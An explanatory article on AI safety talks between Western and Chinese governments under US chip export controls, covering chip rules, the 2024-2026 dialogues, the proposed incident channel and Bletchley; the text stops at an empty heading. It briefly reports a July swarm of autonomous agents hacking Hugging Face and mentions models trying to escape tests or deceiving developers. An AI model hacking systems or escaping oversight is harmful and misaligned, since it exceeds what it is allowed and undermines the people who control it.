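# AI safety engagement between Western and Chinese institutions under chip export controls

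## Who takes part, what the chip controls restrict, and how to judge success

AI safety engagement between Western and Chinese institutions consists of meetings, joint statements, comparisons of safety rules and tests of AI models, all aimed at reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Participants repeatedly raise the worries that AI will help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks and that people will lose control of AI systems. Most of this activity dates from 2023 or later, so nearly all of it has taken place under US export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software or technology abroad or require a license for it. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the chips that developers use to train and run the most capable models, and it has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

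People disagree about whether the controls hinder safety work. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". By that reasoning, the controls would help. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports the remark but treats chip policy as the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity in talks about AI, which would mean that new restrictions damage the talks.

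### The participants

In the United States, some of the same departments handle both AI talks and chip controls. The Commerce Department contains both the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the economic negotiations during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and, according to Fudan University, was also to represent the United States in a planned government dialogue on AI. Six months later, the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing new chip restrictions. In China, the Foreign Ministry speaks publicly about AI talks, while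 the Ministry of Commerce runs the country's own export controls. European governments deal with China separately and do not write the American rules, though the Netherlands, like Japan, restricts sales of chipmaking equipment.

State-backed institutes do much of the technical work. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, and for some time China had no single equivalent. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used open sources to identify five government-linked Chinese bodies that did similar work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, and the Shanghai AI Lab both evaluate models. The lab's SALAD-Bench tests models for toxic content and for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. TC260, a committee of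 the national standards body, writes standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence matter mostly as hosts and partners for foreign experts. China has since unveiled an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network made up largely of institutions the study describes.

These bodies do not all mean the same thing by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that CAICT's test platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". A TC260 standard for generative AI also includes tests of whether a model's output complies with political controls. A Western institute that compares test methods with one of these bodies will find that some tests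 concern catastrophic risk and others censorship.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China own the most capable models. Some companies are also parties to the chip dispute. Nvidia, which designs the chips, lobbied for months to sell more of them to China. On the second day of Trump's Beijing visit, Anthropic published a report warning of loopholes in the controls. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test other organisations' models. University researchers write joint papers and often attend the unofficial meetings.

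Go-betweens connect these groups. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, appears most often. It introduces Chinese and foreign institutions to each other and explains Chinese AI policy to readers abroad. Such organisations have little formal power, but a Western laboratory may have no other easy way to find out whom to contact in Shanghai.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

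Diplomats sort meetings by whom the participants speak for. In official talks, or Track 1, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. In unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, experts and former officials speak only for themselves. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the phrase "track two" in 1981 for these unofficial contacts, which let people try out ideas that no government has approved. In Track 1.5, which falls between the two, serving officials attend an unofficial meeting in a private capacity, so they can listen and report back without committing their governments.

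The track labels fit the Western side better than the Chinese one. Many Chinese participants in Track 2 work for institutes that the state funds or supervises, and foreign participants tend to assume that officials receive an account of the meeting. Track 2 with China is therefore a better channel for messages than the word "unofficial" implies, but a professor's informal remarks do not commit the Chinese government.

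### How the controls work

The American rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. Some provisions apply to items, so any chip above a stated performance level needs a licence for export to China, whoever buys it. Others apply to uses, such as making advanced chips. The Entity List applies to particular organisations. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government list foreign persons it judges a threat to national security or foreign policy and restrict what they receive. Exporters must check the list before a sale. For most listed organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary software that other Chinese buyers could get without a licence, and BIS often starts from a presumption of refusal.

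In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to cover companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended this "affiliates rule" within weeks as part of a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
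| 7 October 2022 | US | BIS requires licences for AI chips above a performance limit and for many chipmaking tools. Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China. |
| 17 October 2023 | US | BIS redraws the limit to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under it, and extends the tool controls to 21 more countries. |
| 2 December 2024 | US | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and further tools. It puts 140 organisations on the Entity List. |
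| 15 January 2025 | US | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a first control on the trained parameters ("weights") of some AI models. |
| April 2025 | US | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. |
| April 2025 | China | The Ministry of Commerce bars exports of dual-use items to 16 US organisations and puts 11 on its "unreliable entity list". |
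| May 2025 | US | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July–August 2025 | US | The administration reverses itself on the H20 and agrees to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | US | Trump says he will allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. |
| 15 January 2026 | US | BIS moves the H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. |
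| 16 October 2026 | China | Two ministries publish draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. |
| 9 November 2026 | Both | Each side suspends some of its measures against the other's organisations for two more months. |
| 19 November 2026 | US | New rules on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad take effect. BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. |

The performance limits rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

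TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of 2022, scores 4,992. The first rule restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the data link, left the processor unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. The rule of October 2023 dropped the link test, which ended those sales, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score. The change of January 2026 was therefore large, and the chip controls have not been a steady pressure since 2022.

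The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its users and keep out unauthorised ones. An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it may test a sample. Applications for Chinese companies' sites in other countries are still presumed refused, so a firm would have some chance of approval for H200s in Shanghai but very little for the same chips in Malaysia. Washington could have used access to these chips as leverage on AI safety, but the published rule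 sets no conditions on the safety of the models that the buyer trains.

Permission did not lead quickly to sales. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to press reports that Fudan University cites, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said that China "chose not to" buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysis attributes the lack of sales more to American terms, including a payment to the US government and the testing in the United States, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s by late August, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to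 25 October, but that it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Two days after her remarks, the new American rules took effect. Chinese companies had been renting the chips they could not import from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. (The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, a term that a presidential order introduced.) The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million.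 That is about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a large training run uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be sent on from there.

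China's own controls restrict technology leaving the country. The October 2026 draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, banning the export of 14 and restricting 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, lists among the proposed bans the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but leaves out access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software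 send a model questions and receive answers. If the ministries adopt the draft in that form, a foreign safety evaluator could still question a Chinese model remotely, but a Chinese laboratory would fall under the controls if it installed a restricted model on the evaluator's own machines.

### What the rules leave alone

None of the American measures forbids people to meet, and most of what people do in a safety dialogue falls outside the regulations. Section 734.7 excludes published information, meaning anything available to the public without limits on further distribution, such as journal articles, freely downloadable code and talks at conferences open to anyone interested. Section 734.8 excludes fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, provided the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Both exclusions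 apply even when the reader or co-author works for an organisation on the Entity List.

The regulations treat a conversation as an export if it reveals controlled "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. This applies inside the United States too, so an American engineer who explains an unpublished chip design to a Chinese visitor in California has exported it to China. A discussion of which AI behaviours should alarm everyone, or whom to call after an accident, doesn't reveal that kind of information.

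The difficulty lies with exchanges that are both technical and private. An invitation-only workshop does not count as publication. A joint test of an unreleased model may lose the exclusion for fundamental research if both sides agree to keep the results confidential, and if the Chinese partner is on the Entity List, giving it unpublished test software could require a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added a specific control on model weights, but BIS never enforced it, and the repeal of November 2026 removed that control, according to Morrison Foerster. The law therefore leaves general discussion almost unrestricted and mainly burdens the detailed, confidential work that evaluators might most want to do together.

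### A yardstick for success

Participants in a dialogue usually call it constructive, so outsiders learn very little from that description. They can better judge the dialogue by four steps, each harder than the last.

1. The parties meet again. A second meeting shows that both sides found the first worth the political cost.
2. They agree a text. A shared statement or list of red lines (things that AI must not do or that nobody may do with it) obliges each side to settle on words that the other can quote back.
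3. An institution changes what it does. A developer adds a test before release, say, or a standards body writes a new risk into its rules.
4. The other side can check the change, through published results, access to the model or an inspector whom both accept.

Suppose a dialogue recommends testing every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The dialogue reaches the second step if the group meets again and signs a statement making that recommendation. It reaches the third when a laboratory that was not running such tests starts to run them, and the fourth when a foreign evaluator can repeat them and get similar results.

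Progress can also be reversed. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an early draft of TC260's standard for generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI systems, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard that grew out of it did not. Anyone judging by the early draft alone would have counted it as a success. The fourth step works only if both sides trust whoever does the checking, as the H200 sales illustrate. The American government wanted an independent laboratory to examine the chips, and the Chinese side saw the examination as a chance to tamper with them.

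Meeting counts measure the first step at best. They rise when a foundation pays for more conferences, they give a ceremonial panel the same weight as a week of joint testing, and they miss meetings that participants keep secret. They are also a poor guide to the effect of export controls, because meetings on AI safety would have multiplied anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, and China dropped its pandemic quarantine for travellers in January 2023.

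An apparent success might have happened without the dialogue. A Chinese developer may adopt a test because a foreign colleague persuaded it, or because a regulator in Beijing was about to require it. The best evidence is a document that cites the dialogue, a participant who can say what changed and when, or a similar institution that stayed away from the talks and did not change. Such evidence is scarce, so many verdicts on particular efforts must remain tentative.

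The same caution applies to the controls, because cause and effect can run in either direction. Good relations can soften the rules, as when the US suspended the affiliates rule, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes China's matching step to the same trade negotiations. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a less formal case. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

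## Official talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip rule, and their second in September 2026. The two presidents also discussed AI at summits before, between and after those meetings, usually in a few sentences. A few participants have since described what happened, but most of the evidence consists of readouts, the short summaries each government publishes after a meeting.

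A government writes its own readout without needing the other side's consent, so the readout shows what that government wants on the record. It is a poor guide to how long the leaders spent on a subject, who raised it or who gave way. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, for instance, a US fact sheet claimed that the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of ridding North Korea of its nuclear weapons. Chinese officials affirmed neither in their statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Four months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a softer line in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

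When both governments publish the same sentence, a reader can be fairly sure that they agreed on it. A claim that appears in only one government's readout needs other support. The absence of a topic from a readout proves very little, since either side can leave out whatever it finds awkward.

### The Biden years

The Biden administration pushed hard to put AI safety on the agenda for Biden and Xi, according to Julian Gewirtz, then senior director for China at the National Security Council. Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder", he recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as the Beijing summit of May 2026 began. Chinese officials were unhappy about the export controls and felt that the request came in the middle of a heated contest over AI. Gewirtz thinks they agreed to talk because other countries were looking to the two strongest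 AI powers for leadership, and because China gave up little by talking. He leaves open whether his side persuaded them or wore them down.

This is an American's account of Chinese motives, and Gewirtz had a stake in the policy. But the dates fit his point that anger over chip controls did not make talks impossible. The United States tightened the controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi agreed to AI talks four weeks later.

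He did so on 15 November, when he met Biden at Woodside, south of San Francisco. The leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and on making it safer. They also reopened the high-level military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The AI talks were a small part of this wider effort to repair relations. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed to hold the AI talks that spring. Woodside reached the first step of the four-step yardstick because the promised meeting took place. It did not reach the second step, an agreed text, because the leaders had only promised to talk.

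The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included technical experts. Diplomats under Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans wanted to compare how the two countries understood and managed AI risks, and complained about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

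The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint text. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Geneva as a "setting up the table" meeting without major agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that it stalled because of who was in the delegations. Their explanation is plausible, because each side was badly placed to answer the other's questions. An engineer sent to discuss model testing cannot lift an export control, and a diplomat sent to protest about chips probably cannot explain how a laboratory in Shanghai checks its models for dangerous abilities.

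The Geneva talks did not reach even the first step. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round but never held it.

The Biden team's one substantive result came at the presidents' last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that their armed forces should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear commitment, so it reaches the second step. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the commitment. People involved in unofficial dialogues have also claimed to have prepared the ground for official talks. The public record doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

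The commitment is also narrow. It covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the warning systems and intelligence analysis on which a leader would base that decision. A president could keep full formal control and still act on a false alarm from an AI system. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has proposed that Britain, France and Russia join the commitment, and that the United States and China work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and would have the two countries negotiate red lines for its use in those systems.

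Neither government has published any change in practice resulting from the Lima commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. American policy had already required a human "in the loop" since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the new element was China's public agreement. No outsider can inspect either country's nuclear command system to check whether the commitment is being kept.

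### A gap, then a dialogue agreed in Beijing

The talks stopped when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gewirtz said that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety, and that a dialogue about it was a non-starter because "the United States didn't even want it". The administration loosened several chip rules during 2025, but that alone did not lead the two governments to resume talks on AI.

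Gewirtz attributes the change of mind in spring 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. Anthropic briefed the government on it about a month before Trump flew to Beijing. Chinese reactions are harder to establish. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had heard from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some said officials regarded Mythos as one more cyber problem, while others described officials who were shaken and wanted to talk. Sheehan thought the Americans were pushing the subject, though he said this view did not rest on inside information.

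Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had held a constructive exchange on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. It gave no agenda and named no participants. On 19 May, the ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

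The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent said the aim would be to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda. Sheehan's explanation, which he called half-baked, was that China feels less besieged by foreign terrorists than the United States does and worries more about the American government. Gewirtz disagreed, arguing that the Communist Party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst case. He attributed its relative calm about AI and biological weapons to assumptions about AI's capabilities that may be changing. If he is right, a convincing test result on those capabilities could move Beijing towards Bessent's agenda, though it would help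 less if Sheehan's explanation is correct.

Chinese scholars writing around the time of the visit favoured talks, with conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that the two countries exchange incident reports and methods of model evaluation. She warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow topics. One was a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. These scholars did not speak for their government, though several of their proposals resemble what the presidents later agreed.

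Bessent expected the talks, the first step under the May agreement, to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the governments were aiming for a date before Xi's visit to Washington, and the talks did start before the visit.

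### New York, 20 September 2026

He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's economic negotiations, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Most of the agenda was trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, and gives no detail beyond the fact that the teams discussed it.

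Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed, that the two sides might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he did not explain how the system would work.

On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless, but the two sides still discussed AI twelve days later.

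They also had a recent example of an AI incident. In July a swarm of about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If such a swarm had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the American government had ordered the attack. A call from Washington relaying the company's explanation could have prevented retaliation, if the officials believed it.

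China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments had already held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva. By the New York meeting, AI had moved from security officials and diplomats to trade negotiators, who now handled AI risk along with tariffs and a trade truce that includes some export controls.

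Having Bessent and He lead the talks has an advantage, since both can reach their presidents. But the talks may lack technical expertise. China Daily's report names nobody who tests models, although such people may have attended. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical skill in evaluating models with national security authority, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. In the United States, for example, CAISI tests models while the Treasury secretary leads the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, and they would keep export controls off the agenda.

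No text came out of New York. Its result was the notification proposal, which the presidents took up within the week.

### Two texts of the Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among his main requests. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He added that China agreed and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

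The two governments then published nearly matching accounts of the results. The White House released its version late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China released its version on Saturday, as the seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
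|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
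| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

The American and Chinese texts agree in substance, which officials must have negotiated together, and most of the differences are small. The American text describes the dialogue as already running, in line with Bessent's statement in New York, while the Chinese text describes it as still to be set up. The deadlines also differ, so a session in October would have met the American one but missed the Chinese one.

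The name is the only open disagreement. The White House said that Xi had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing's own list does not mention this. Neither side seems to have intended a difference in scope, and the administration uses the term for AI in general. Researchers, though, normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader of the American text might think that the channel covers only those.

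Neither text defines "incident", which is a bigger problem than the name. A hacking swarm would presumably qualify. It's less clear whether a government should report a stolen model, a laboratory test in which a model tried to escape, or a wave of fraud by criminals using AI. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other.

The Washington summit reached the second step of the yardstick, because each government can quote the other's commitment to a specific thing they will build. None of China's eight items mentions chips, so if Xi pressed for looser export controls, China published no concession on them. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank,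 who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

Officials on both sides soon set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said China was willing to use it but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva. The two governments can hold a bilateral dialogue without resolving their disagreement over global governance, but they will find it hard to extend any result to an agreement with other countries.

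### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

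An exchange on testing would go further than anything in the September texts, and it is close to what Sheehan had recommended in May. He had very low expectations of a grand bargain or a hotline and wanted technical officials to discuss how to evaluate models. He argued that Chinese laboratories test much less for severe risks than American ones, partly because they already spend so much effort complying with their own government's rules. Better Chinese testing would make Americans safer too, but a method for testing a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it. Sheehan concluded from conversations with evaluators that the two sides could still share fairly general information about their methods.

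If a Chinese laboratory adopted a test after such an exchange, the dialogue would reach the third step. So far, the only evidence for the plan is Bessent's statement that he expected it.

On 16 November the United States announced the new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. The limits took effect on the 19th, but Trump and Xi still met that day for about an hour on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm encounter, with Xi welcoming Trump at the airport. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

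At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he opposed it because it could harm innovation. In Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the readout, Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Chinese editors were thus willing to print Trump's term when they reported his words, though they used "artificial intelligence" when they reported Xi's.

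Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is compatible with his remarks to the other leaders, since he could reject worldwide rules and still accept a modest understanding with China. But the Xinhua readout does not mention an agreement on guardrails. The claim does not reach the second step, because only Trump's account supports it and the guardrails were not defined. Shenzhen counts as a first-step result because both leaders again kept AI on the agenda.

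### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

English-language news coverage up to early December contains no report that the dialogue held its November session. The Xinhua readout from Shenzhen mentions neither a session nor the incident channel, though the two leaders did agree to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, which could include AI. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the session did not take place. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, which Bessent had planned to attend, or Chinese-language outlets may have covered a session that foreign ones missed. Until one of the governments confirms a meeting, it is unclear whether they have taken even the first step promised in September.

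The channel also lacks public operating details. Sun Chenghao said in September that it could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises, and that it did not require the two countries to trust each other first. He said it would need designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents, and procedures for emergency communication. The September texts include none of these. In November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, but Reuters reported no further details from his speech. Officials may have settled the details privately, but there is no public sign of an office at either end, a threshold for using the channel, or a time limit for giving notice. A staffed channel with written procedures would reach the third step. A joint exercise could then move it towards the fourth by showing each side whether the other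 responded.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, pointed to another omission, the private sector. Engineers at the company that runs a model will usually be the first to notice that it has done something dangerous. The published agreement does not require companies to tell their governments about such incidents, so an official with a direct line to Beijing might not learn of one until it was already public.

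Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have a mixed record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and of practical use to both sides. They recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on this experience and sets up communication lines before a crisis. But even the maritime talks have depended on the wider relationship. China cancelled them in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two militaries did not resume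 them until April 2024.

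## European governments and meetings hosted by third countries

Britain, France and Singapore, which did not write the American chip rules, have each drawn Chinese officials or scientists into work on AI safety. If those rules were the main obstacle to engagement, China should have gone further with these three governments than with Washington. The comparison is imperfect because European states have some controls of their own, though Singapore is a more neutral case. The Netherlands has required licences for certain advanced chipmaking machines since September 2023, and Britain and France added controls on some semiconductor technology in spring 2024. These measures are much narrower than the American ones, and none of them names China.

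### Bletchley Park

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and its decision to invite China was controversial at home. In September, an MP had asked the government how the invitation might affect national security (UK Parliament, 2023). Singer (2024) defends the decision in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, arguing that no country wants terrorists to build bioweapons with AI or wants models to deceive their developers, and that Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

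The summit opened two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, and China still sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He said that Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", accidentally or deliberately, but did not commit to any particular test or threshold.

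Ten countries and several leading technology companies also backed a separate paper on testing new models for safety, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. China had agreed on what the danger was, but it was not one of the ten, and the practical arrangements for testing went ahead without it.

Chinese scientists took part in the follow-up research. Britain funded the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its advisory panel, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

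### France and Britain in direct talks with China

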